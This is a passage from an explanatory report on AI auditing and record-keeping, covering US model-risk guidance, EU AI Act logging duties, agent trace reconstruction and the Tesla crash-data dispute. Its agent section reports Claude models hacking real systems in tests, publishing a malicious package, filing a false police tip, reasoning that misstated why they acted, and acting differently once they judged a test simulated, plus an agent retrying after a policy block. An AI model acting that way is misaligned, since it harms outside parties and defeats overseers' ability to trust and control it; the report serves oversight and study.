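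The agencies had reasonable grounds for writing less. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, points out that a practice that suits one bank may be inappropriate for another with different risks. A bank that must describe every minor model in detail has less time for the few that could ruin it. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance didn't require community banks to validate their models every year. The new text keeps the parts that would have helped most at JPMorgan, including testing, comparison with real outcomes and "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts with enough standing to get a model changed.

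The London Whale case also gives some support to this side. Detailed guidance was in force but didn't prevent the failure, and a trader pressured the reviewers even though they were a separate group. JPMorgan needed someone to test the spreadsheet more than it needed a longer description of the method.

The main argument against the change is that a bank that does too little may be harder to correct. SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. They can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. But an examiner who finds thin documentation would have to show that it endangers the bank, which is much easier after a large loss than before one. Validators inside banks may also lose some leverage, because under SR 11-7 they could tell a reluctant developer that regulators expected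 a document an outsider could follow.

Losing the advice on code changes seems worse than shortening the passage on documentation. JPMorgan's task force had the bank's full cooperation and still couldn't find out when the error was introduced. With a log of changes to the formulas, it could have looked up the date of the error and probably who made it.

### AI in banks after the change

The agencies excluded AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or other content, from SR 26-2 because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems through its own risk management. SR 26-2 still covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI.

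As a result, the guidance can cover only part of a single decision. Suppose an AI agent extracts an applicant's income from their bank statements, and a conventional credit-scoring model uses that figure to calculate a score. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent regularly misses the income of self-employed people, a validator who tests only the scoring model will find that it works as designed.

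American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepted that the technology's speed makes definitive guidance impractical but argued that banks must still confront its risks. The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, and the ABA Banking Journal (2026) published a statement welcoming the plan.

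Supervisors began asking about AI before they had written rules. By June 2026, they were raising it in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had usable tools.

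Some politicians want firmer action. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which excluded agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing risks from AI, asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

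The OCC's later framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) covers banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Its 16 components include extensions to model risk management, testing, "Documentation & Auditability", and internal audit with independent challenge. Federal examiners therefore have a list of subjects to raise about the AI that SR 26-2 does not cover. Giving a bank's running agent a few bank statements with known incomes, and checking what it extracts, would be the equivalent of typing two rates into the spreadsheet.

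## The EU AI Act duty to keep logs

JPMorgan's task force had no log that could show when the spreadsheet error occurred. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. No provider has had to comply yet, and the European standard on how to comply is still a draft.

The legal text is short. The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that are relevant for three purposes:

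- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification. For every other use, the provider decides which events are relevant. The provider of the promotion system in the Spanish guides could log every recommendation and the data behind it, or log little more than software errors and argue that this is enough.

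Article 12 also requires only that a system be able to keep logs, so a compliant system will leave no log if the deployer switches logging off. The provider can prevent this by making logging impossible to switch off, or by telling deployers to leave it on in the instructions for use, which the Act obliges them to follow. An auditor should check the logging settings and ask about any period with no entries.

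### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

The duty to keep logs falls on providers under Article 19 and on deployers under Article 26(6), both of which AESIA (2025) quotes in its guide to records. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions with record-keeping duties under EU financial law keep the logs as part of the records they keep under that law.

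Who controls a log depends on where the system runs. If an employer uses the promotion system through the vendor's website, the vendor probably holds the log of recommendations, while the employer's software records who was promoted. An auditor would need both to learn how often managers followed the recommendations, and either company could delete its records after six months.

By contrast, the provider must keep the technical file for ten years. Suppose that in January 2028 the system advises against promoting an employee, and in July the employer deletes the log. In September, the employee learns that the system recommended a less experienced colleague. A regulator could still obtain the design description and the signed bias tests, but might find no record of what the system recommended about her or which data it used.

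Six months is only a minimum, and a log of promotion decisions arguably needs to be kept at least until employees can no longer challenge the decisions. That seems the better reading of the Act's phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose", but no court has ruled on it. Companies have reasons to keep logs only for the minimum period, since old logs cost money to store and may contain evidence against them.

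AESIA recommends keeping records for as long as someone may need to analyse past decisions, for example to check for discrimination. It also says that records involved in legal proceedings must be kept until someone authorises their deletion. This protects evidence only if the proceedings start before the scheduled deletion, so it would not help the employee in the example.

### A search of station video

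Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. These systems have special logging rules because technical inaccuracies can produce biased results, particularly regarding age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability, according to an early draft of the Act quoted by BSI, the British standards body.

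AESIA illustrates the rules with a face-recognition system that records when employees arrive at work. This is a doubtful example, because employees who deliberately look into a camera take an active part. The draft European standard on logging has a clearer example, in which investigators working after an event compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people.

The table contains an invented log entry for such a search. The last column shows whether Article 12 expressly requires the information.

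| Field | Entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Start of use | 14 March 2028, 09:00:00 (UTC+1) | Yes |
| End of use | 14 March 2028, 11:30:00 (UTC+1) | Yes |
| Reference database | National list of wanted people | Yes |
| Version of the database | 212, containing 1,840 people | No |
| Input that led to a match | Face image 388 from camera 7, filmed on 13 March at 17:42:08 | Yes |
| People who verified the result | Officers 117 and 204 | Yes |
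| Person matched | Number 951 on the list | No |
| Similarity score | 0.91, where the system reports a match from 0.88 | No |
| Officers' decisions | 117 confirmed the match at 10:05; 204 rejected it at 10:11 | No |
| Software version | 4.2 | No |
| Faces searched during this use | 20,000 | No |

An auditor can tell from the required fields alone when the police used the system, which list they searched and whose face produced a match. The auditor can also look at the image and compare the times with the officers' shifts and any permission for the search.

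The required fields could also mislead the auditor about the verification. Under Article 14(5), the police may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two officers disagreed, so the police must not act on this match. But an auditor who saw only their numbers might assume that both had confirmed it. A single officer's number wouldn't prove a violation either, because EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

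The optional fields let an auditor repeat the search with the image, version 212 of the list, version 4.2 of the software and the threshold of 0.88, and check whether the score is still 0.91. This might be impossible with only the name of the list, since the police add people to it and remove them all the time. AESIA's sample record adds some of the missing information, including the person identified, the system's confidence and any software updates.

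### People the system failed to match

Suppose the search produced 25 matches, of which the officers confirmed 5 and rejected 20. If the officers were right, 80% of the matches were wrong. An auditor who also knows that the system searched 20,000 faces can calculate that about 1 face in 1,000 produced a false match. The minimum log doesn't include the number of faces searched, although recording it would require no extra personal data.

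Neither version of the log shows how many wanted people the system missed. The log would be the same whether only the five confirmed people walked through the station or ten wanted people did and the system missed half of them, because Article 12 requires the input data only for searches that led to a match. An auditor therefore can't use the log to find out whether the system misses women more often than men. If four of the five were men, the system might have missed several women, or fewer wanted women might have walked through.

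The police could make the log look better by making the system worse at finding people. If they raised the threshold from 0.88 to 0.95, an auditor would probably find fewer false matches. The system would also miss more wanted people, but the log would not record those misses.

To measure the misses, the auditor has to test the system. For example, 50 volunteers could add their photographs to a test list and walk past the cameras. If the system finds 40 of them, it has missed 20%, and the true miss rate for people like them under those conditions is probably between about 10% and 34%. Comparing the miss rates for men and women would require many more volunteers.

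The minimum log is also weak evidence of misuse. If an officer searches the database for a photograph of a neighbour and finds nothing, Article 12 requires the log to record the time of use and the name of the database. It doesn't require the photograph, because there was no match, or the officer's name, because there was no result to verify. EU data-protection law for the police separately requires logs that identify, as far as possible, who consulted personal data. An auditor investigating misuse should ask for those logs too.

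### The draft European standard

A provider of any other high-risk system must work out what to log from Article 12's three purposes. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18229-1, to help with this. The May 2026 draft of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

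This definition would help auditors check whether the technical file describes the version in use. To satisfy it, a log would need to identify that version and record enough about each use for auditors to tell whether the provider intended that use. For example, if an employer used the promotion system to choose people for dismissal, auditors should be able to see that from the log.

However, a system can run exactly as approved and still treat people badly. Version 4.2 of the face-recognition system might miss half the wanted women in every search, and a log could still prove that the police used the approved version for its intended purpose. The definition also mentions only authorities and providers, so it doesn't require the log to make sense to the deployer or to the person the system misidentified.

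The draft defines an event as a change in the state of the system or its circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. If an automatic insulin pump should receive a blood-sugar reading every five minutes and one doesn't arrive, the provider can treat the missing reading as an event and log it. Without that entry, an investigator might not be able to tell whether the sensor failed or the pump didn't respond to it.

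The draft groups events by the purposes in Article 12, according to its contents list from DIN, the German standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The examples below are invented and concern the promotion system.

| Group of events in the draft | Example |
|---|---|
| Events for analysing hazardous situations | The system recommends none of the 40 women it evaluates in one department |
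| Events indicating a possible substantial modification | A customer starts using it to select people for dismissal |
| Events for monitoring after sale | A manager's final decision on each recommendation |
| Events that help the deployer monitor the system | A warning that an employee's last two appraisals are missing |

How much a provider must log depends on the harm that could result. The provider first determines the level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, then uses a table of traceability levels that links characteristics of each hazardous situation to extra requirements. For example, if the harm would be irreversible, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

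For some systems, this would mean keeping logs for far longer than six months. An insulin-dosing system can harm a patient within hours by giving a large overdose, but slightly low doses over many years can also damage the eyes and kidneys. Storage cost is a poor reason to delete such a system's log early, since one entry every five minutes comes to about 1.05 million entries in ten years, or roughly half a gigabyte at 500 bytes each. Ten years of video from a busy station would cost far more to store.

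But the rule depends on how the provider describes the harm. The promotion system's provider could call a lost promotion reversible because the employee can apply again next year. The employee might reply that she will never recover the lost pay and experience. A provider that wants a shorter retention period has an incentive to call the harm reversible, so an auditor should read the provider's reasoning as well as check the period.

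### Choosing what to log

AESIA suggests that providers start from the risks they have already identified. For each measure against a risk, the provider asks whether it will need evidence of a particular event and, if so, designs a record of that event. In the promotion example, the risk is discrimination. The suggested record contains the time of each action, the user who performed it, the candidate's profile, the scores and comments, and the final decision with its justification. An auditor could use this record to compare, for example, how often managers overruled recommendations for men and for women.

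This method is sensible, but a provider that logs only what its own risk analysis suggests may have no data on the failures it overlooked. Boeing had misjudged repeated MCAS activations, but investigators had data on them because regulators had chosen what flight recorders must capture. The draft European standard partly addresses this problem by calling for continual reassessment of which events to log, though reassessment can't recover events that weren't logged earlier.

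The guide also suggests dividing the work. The person who runs the AI system might decide which records it needs, while someone outside its development and administration is responsible for capturing them. This makes it harder for one person to leave out embarrassing events. A small company may have too few people to divide the work this way.

The technical file should help an auditor understand these choices, but it may contain little about them. According to AESIA, only two points in Annex IV relate directly to keeping records, those on test logs and on monitoring after release. AESIA recommends that the provider also document how it chose which events to log, where it stores the logs, who can open them and when it deletes them.

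### The international logging standard

The draft European standard refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for the technical details. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard covers the technology of AI logging in general, and the European one connects it to the AI Act. A provider following the European standard will therefore have to read both.

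ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard, describes the typical parts of a log entry: the time, the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and the event's severity. Three kinds of activity can trigger an entry: normal operation, such as a user's request; automated monitoring, such as a check that detects bias; and human oversight, such as an operator's intervention.

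The draft also lists what the system's documentation must explain, including some items that would be very useful in an audit. Providers must justify how they decide which events are relevant and how accurate the timestamps are. They must also specify what the system does if the log's memory fills up, because overwriting the oldest entries during a busy week could erase the evidence of an earlier fault, and stopping recording would end the log when the system is under most strain.

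VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, indicates that much of the required information concerns software errors: codes, messages, severity, repeated attempts and recovery. These details help engineers repair a system. They won't help much to detect unfair results from a system that works as designed, because rejecting a qualified woman doesn't generate an error code. To detect those, the provider would have to log the system's decisions or check for bias.

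Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard had just reached its final draft and that the European one had entered its enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), dates the comment period from 28 May to 27 July 2026. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date, which would leave providers of Annex III systems about six months before their duties begin. The legal presumption of compliance will apply only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

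EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, is further ahead than the logging draft. BSI published the British version in July 2026, according to *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026). The standard requires broader traceability, including how a provider specified, developed and tested a system, and the logging draft takes its basic definition from it.

In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies work. Their decisions can matter to people harmed by AI, because the wording of the table of traceability levels could determine whether a log still exists when someone needs it.

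### Full logs and data protection

Auditors generally want logs to contain everything, but EU data-protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Logs can contain sensitive data, such as faces, blood-sugar levels and managers' comments about their staff. Some checks for discrimination require more sensitive data. For example, AESIA's promotion record includes alerts about frequent promotion of people of one gender or ethnicity, which the system can't produce without that information.

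Pseudonyms can ease this conflict. The employer replaces each name with a code and keeps the key in a separate system that few people can open. An auditor could then compare recommendations for men and women, or follow one employee's scores over several years, without knowing who anyone is. If an employee complains, an authorised person can use the key to find her entries. The protection is weaker in small groups, because a job title and joining date may identify the only woman in a team. It doesn't work for photographs of faces, which must stay recognisable for the system to repeat a match.

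Another approach is to restrict access. AESIA recommends recording who opened the logs, when, from where and with what level of permission. It also suggests making a separate copy for everyday use, so that nobody has to touch the original. According to VDE, the international draft allows third parties to receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. An auditor can avoid taking copies by analysing the logs on the deployer's computers, but then has to trust the deployer's software to return every relevant entry.

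Deletion rules can treat parts of a log differently. An employer might delete managers' comments after a year but keep the scores, the final decisions and the version number for five. AESIA says that every deletion must be authorised and documented. These records help auditors tell a routine deletion from one made the day after a complaint.

Data-protection law doesn't always require short retention. ICO's *How long can we keep logs for?*, the UK regulator's guidance on logs required under the data-protection rules for law enforcement, says to keep them no longer than necessary for their purpose. But organisations must also consider that the logs may be needed later for an internal investigation or criminal case. An employer or police force that writes down such a purpose in advance has a much better justification for keeping a log than one that keeps everything in case it proves useful.

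The conflict is hardest to resolve for false matches. In the station example, the 20 rejected images probably show innocent people who walked past a camera and have a strong interest in getting their faces removed from a police log. These images are also the best evidence of the system's mistakes. Article 12 requires the log to include them, and the six-month minimum applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise. As a compromise, an independent reviewer could examine a sample within six months, after which the police would delete the images and keep only the scores, decisions and totals. An auditor arriving in the seventh month could still calculate how often officers rejected a match, but could no longer check whether those rejections were correct.

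## Reconstructing what an AI agent did

The AI Act's logging duties haven't begun, but some developers already keep detailed records of what their AI agents do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, is based on such records. It describes actions that no one at Anthropic intended, which Claude models took on other organisations' websites, some run by US government agencies.

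Anthropic found most of these cases by searching old transcripts. A transcript is the record of one run, including the model's instructions, its written reasoning, and each action and result. The search began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice target and isn't supposed to have internet access. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into real systems in three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for the testing organisation METR, Anthropic noticed that the scan had missed a group that contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Anthropic found no other incident as serious.

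*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for less serious cases only after searching for serious ones. In one of these cases, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. In another, it sent the police a false tip about a murder.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it had seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description of the killer.

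Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it did so on 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic had the transcript, so missing records can't explain the delay. The more likely reason is that Anthropic first searched for break-ins, and a polite message on a public form doesn't look like one.

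The transcript helped explain what went wrong. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. An auditor who saw only the tip might have assumed that the model ignored a clear instruction.

The police also had a record of the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that, after Anthropic contacted them, the police found the tip in the website's files and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. Neither record was enough on its own, because the tip didn't identify its sender (the model had left the name and contact fields blank) and the transcript couldn't show what happened to the tip after the model sent it.

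The public still can't tell how common such behaviour is. Rijo points out that Anthropic didn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic's report also contains no independent verification of the cases, although the police found the false tip in their own records. METR has agreed to investigate the four earlier incidents and will have wide access to transcripts and staff.

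### What an agent's log needs to contain

An auditor trying to explain an agent's action needs to know:

- who gave the agent its task, and what it had permission to do
- which version of the model ran, with what settings and standing instructions
- what the agent read, including documents and messages
- each use of a tool, such as a search engine or payment system, with the exact request and the result
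- who approved an action, and what they saw when they approved it
- which agent passed work to which, if there were several

Many monitoring tools use a common format for this information, the open-source standard OpenTelemetry. It divides a trace into steps called "spans". Each span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the step that started it, so an auditor can rebuild the order of events even if the steps ran on different companies' computers. But prompts and tool requests often contain personal data, and OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI have treated recording their content as optional, so a trace can follow the standard and still omit what matters most.

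*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds that existing records often leave out failed attempts, approvals and handovers between agents. In the paper's example, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. A log of those two actions looks routine, but it would look quite different if it also showed that a policy check had blocked a first version of the email, and that the agent had changed the text and tried again.

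An agent's trace, like the promotion system's logs, may be split between companies. An employer might have the employee's request and the manager's approval, while a software vendor has the messages between agents and a bank has the payment record.

### A payment to the wrong supplier

Suppose a company uses one agent to pay invoices and another to look up suppliers' details, and the company pays £1,840 to the wrong firm. The invented trace below contains the information listed above.

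| Step | Time | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:10 | Employee 14 tells the payments agent: "Pay invoice 4471 from Harlow Print." The attached invoice is for £1,840. The agent may pay up to £5,000, but needs a manager's approval above £1,000. |
| 2 | 09:02:12 | The payments agent (model version 3.1) asks the records agent (version 2.4) for Harlow Print's bank account. |
| 3 | 09:02:15 | The records agent searches the supplier database for "Harlow". Result: Harlow Paint, account ending 7731; Harlow Print, account ending 2208. |
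| 4 | 09:02:17 | The records agent replies to step 2: "Account ending 7731." |
| 5 | 09:02:20 | The payments agent asks Manager 3 for approval, displaying "Invoice 4471, Harlow Print, £1,840". |
| 6 | 09:14:05 | Manager 3 approves. |
| 7 | 09:14:07 | The payments agent tells the bank to pay £1,840 to the account ending 7731. Result: payment accepted. |

The auditor can work backwards from step 7. The payments agent used the account number it received in step 4. The search in step 3 returned the right account as well as the wrong one, so the database was correct and the records agent chose the wrong supplier. The records agent had also made this mistake more likely by searching for "Harlow" instead of the full name. The manager could have caught the error, but the approval screen showed the name from the invoice and not the account that would receive the money.

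The company would want to fix both the search and the approval screen. That would be much harder if the log had left out even one kind of information.

| Missing from the log | Question the auditor can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| The agent's permissions | Was the agent allowed to make this payment? |
| The invoice | Was £1,840 the right amount? |
| The model versions | Which other payments might have the same problem? |
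| The search term | Did the agent search too broadly, or did the database return a supplier it shouldn't have? |
| The search result | Was the database wrong, or did the agent choose wrongly? |
| The contents of the approval screen | Did the manager overlook the wrong account, or never see it? |
| The link between steps 2 and 4 | If the records agent was handling several requests at once, which payment was its answer for? |
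| The bank's response | Did the money leave the company? |

The search result is probably the most valuable of these and one of the easiest to lose. An engineer might save space by recording only that a search succeeded. The auditor could look in the database today, but someone may have corrected it since the agent searched it.

Finding the mistake is easy in a trace with seven steps, but the runs in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested how well language models could locate the errors in failures collected from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. Today's models are much more capable and would probably score higher.

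Part of the difficulty is deciding which step counts as the error. Zhang and colleagues chose the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. In the payment example, that mistake is step 3 if a search for the full name would have returned only Harlow Print, and step 4 if it would still have returned both firms. Someone responsible for the company's financial controls might reasonably choose step 5 instead.

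### Replaying the run

An auditor may not be able to confirm the explanation by giving the agents the same task again, because the agents could easily pay the right supplier the second time. Language models usually generate words partly at random, and small differences in how a provider's servers process requests can change the output even when an engineer turns this randomness off. The provider may also have updated the model, and the database may have changed.

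With the trace, the auditor can run a better experiment than repeating the whole task. They can start at step 3, give the records agent the saved search result, and see which account it picks. Suppose it picks the wrong one in 40 of 100 attempts. A single replay would then have had a 60% chance of picking the right account, and that result might have persuaded the auditor that the log was wrong. If the auditor puts Harlow Print first in the list and the errors fall to 5 in 100, the order of the results was an important part of the cause. The auditor needs the original version of the model for this experiment, and a simulated bank to run the later steps too.

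Anthropic used this method on three of its cybersecurity incidents. In one, an internal research model eventually realised that it was attacking a real system and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the run from different points, the model continued the attack in most cases, so Anthropic concluded that the model may have stopped by luck. Someone who read only the transcript might have concluded that the model behaved responsibly once it knew the facts.

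Replays can also mislead, because the model may notice that the situation isn't real. Anthropic built a simulated version of another of the incidents and tested newer models in it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acted in seriously harmful ways in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5, the model in the original incident. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

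### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and transcripts often include this text. It may not show why the agent acted as it did, which is the hardest thing for an auditor to establish. The model produces the text in the same way as its other output, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons determined the action.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' stated reasoning mentioned a hint that had been added to a test question and had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the incident with Claude Mythos 5 raised the same problem in 2026.

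During a test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In its July report, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September, writing that it should have avoided strong claims based "solely on what Claude said it believed".

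Two experiments changed Anthropic's mind about why Mythos 5 had carried out the attacks. In the first, Anthropic edited parts of the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then reran them. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a sincere mistake about the simulation had been the main cause, clearer evidence should have led to fewer attacks. In the second, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual results from the run, without the earlier steps. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. The model could therefore understand the evidence, and Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning during the incident was biased towards continuing.

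Written reasoning sometimes does reflect why an agent acted. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its actions did depend on the assumption it had written down.

An auditor can also use written reasoning to decide what to test. Suppose the records agent had written "Harlow Paint is probably Harlow Print's new name". The auditor could add a note to the saved search result that the two firms are unrelated and run the step another 100 times. If the agent still chose Harlow Paint in about 40 of those runs, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

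The same caution applies to the false murder tip. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible given the task, but the company says its view of these cases may change with further analysis.

### Tests of whether agents are auditable

Nian and colleagues propose five properties that an agent system needs before anyone can audit it properly:

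- **Action recoverability:** the log contains the important actions, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** it also contains the circumstances, such as retries, approvals and handovers.
- **Policy checkability:** an auditor can determine from the log whether the agent followed a given rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** the auditor can trace an action back through the tools, agents and people involved.
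- **Evidence integrity:** nobody can alter the log without detection, for example because each entry contains a hash of the one before.

Under the third property, a rule can be followed, broken or undecidable, much like the verdicts in Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if it depends on information that none of the relevant log entries contains, however many events the log includes. The company in the payment example requires a manager's approval above £1,000. If its software never recorded approvals, a log of a million payments couldn't show whether a given large payment had followed the rule.

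The result covers only rules that a computer can check. A rule such as "Don't reveal anything that could identify the customer" is harder to check because someone has to judge what would identify the customer.

The researchers support their argument with three sets of tests. In the first, they scanned six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with a program that looks for security weaknesses in an agent's code. It reported 617 weaknesses and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

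This is only indirect evidence about auditing. Nian and colleagues reasonably argue that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but a program could have an unsafe tool and still log every use of it. Their review of earlier research is more relevant. None of the approaches they examined had all five properties, and only two protected records against tampering.

The second set of tests measured the delay added by a program called Aegis. It intercepts each tool request before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval, and writes a signed log entry. Over 1,000 requests, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so an agent that made 200 requests would lose less than two seconds in a run of several minutes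 or more. These figures don't cover log storage or the time people spend on approvals, which was almost 12 minutes for the manager in the payment example.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. The researchers picked the attacks by hand, and even with a random sample of 48, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also built a tool that blocked every case from its October report in the company's own test. That test is a sensible minimum, but an auditor would want to see the tool tested on cases its designers hadn't seen.

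Aegis only partly solves the problem of responsibility, because it records which agent made a request but not always who passed the task to that agent. In the payment example, its log might show the instruction to the bank without showing that the account number came from the records agent.

The third set of tests explored what an auditor can do when logs are missing. The researchers had agents slightly adjust their word choice as they wrote, leaving a statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, this linked 82% to 87% of the text to the agent that wrote it. In a harder test, with all the agents' names removed, the figure was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. Even 24% is too low to justify blaming a particular agent. The pattern also has to be there from the start, and it can't recover a search result that nobody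 saved.

All three sets of tests used the researchers' own tools, and nobody has yet shown all five properties working together in one deployed system. Nian and colleagues suggest that developers meanwhile publish an "Auditability Card" covering each property and what happens when logs are missing. Like a model card, it would contain the developer's own claims. But an auditor could check many of them by giving the agent a harmless task, such as paying £1 to a test account, and looking for each step in the log.

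## Missing crash data and how to make logs trustworthy

Anthropic found its agents' unintended actions by searching its own transcripts. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the victims' lawyers depended on Tesla to search its own records. Tesla told them it had never received the data they wanted, but the data had been on its servers all along.

### The crash data Tesla couldn't find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot switched on, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, arguing that a defect in Autopilot had caused the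 crash.

After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs the relevant data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video that shows what the car detected and what it was about to do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers for the identifiers of the car's Autopilot computer and the trip. It found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but neither identifier, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

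In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' expert, a hacker known as greentheonly who had recovered data from many damaged Teslas, objected strongly because starting the computer could trigger updates that destroy evidence. He worked on a forensic copy instead and found the missing crash data within minutes. The car had marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do after an upload, but nothing had overwritten it yet. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

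The police had missed an earlier chance to get the data. About two months after the crash, one of Tesla's lawyers arranged a visit to a Tesla service centre, and an investigator took the computers there. A technician copied some files and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data at the time of the visit.

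Tesla says it made an honest mistake. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and told the jury it would never have thought of hiding data that helped its case. But an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the central database, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had the data all along. Perhaps the deletion removed the index entries and left the files.

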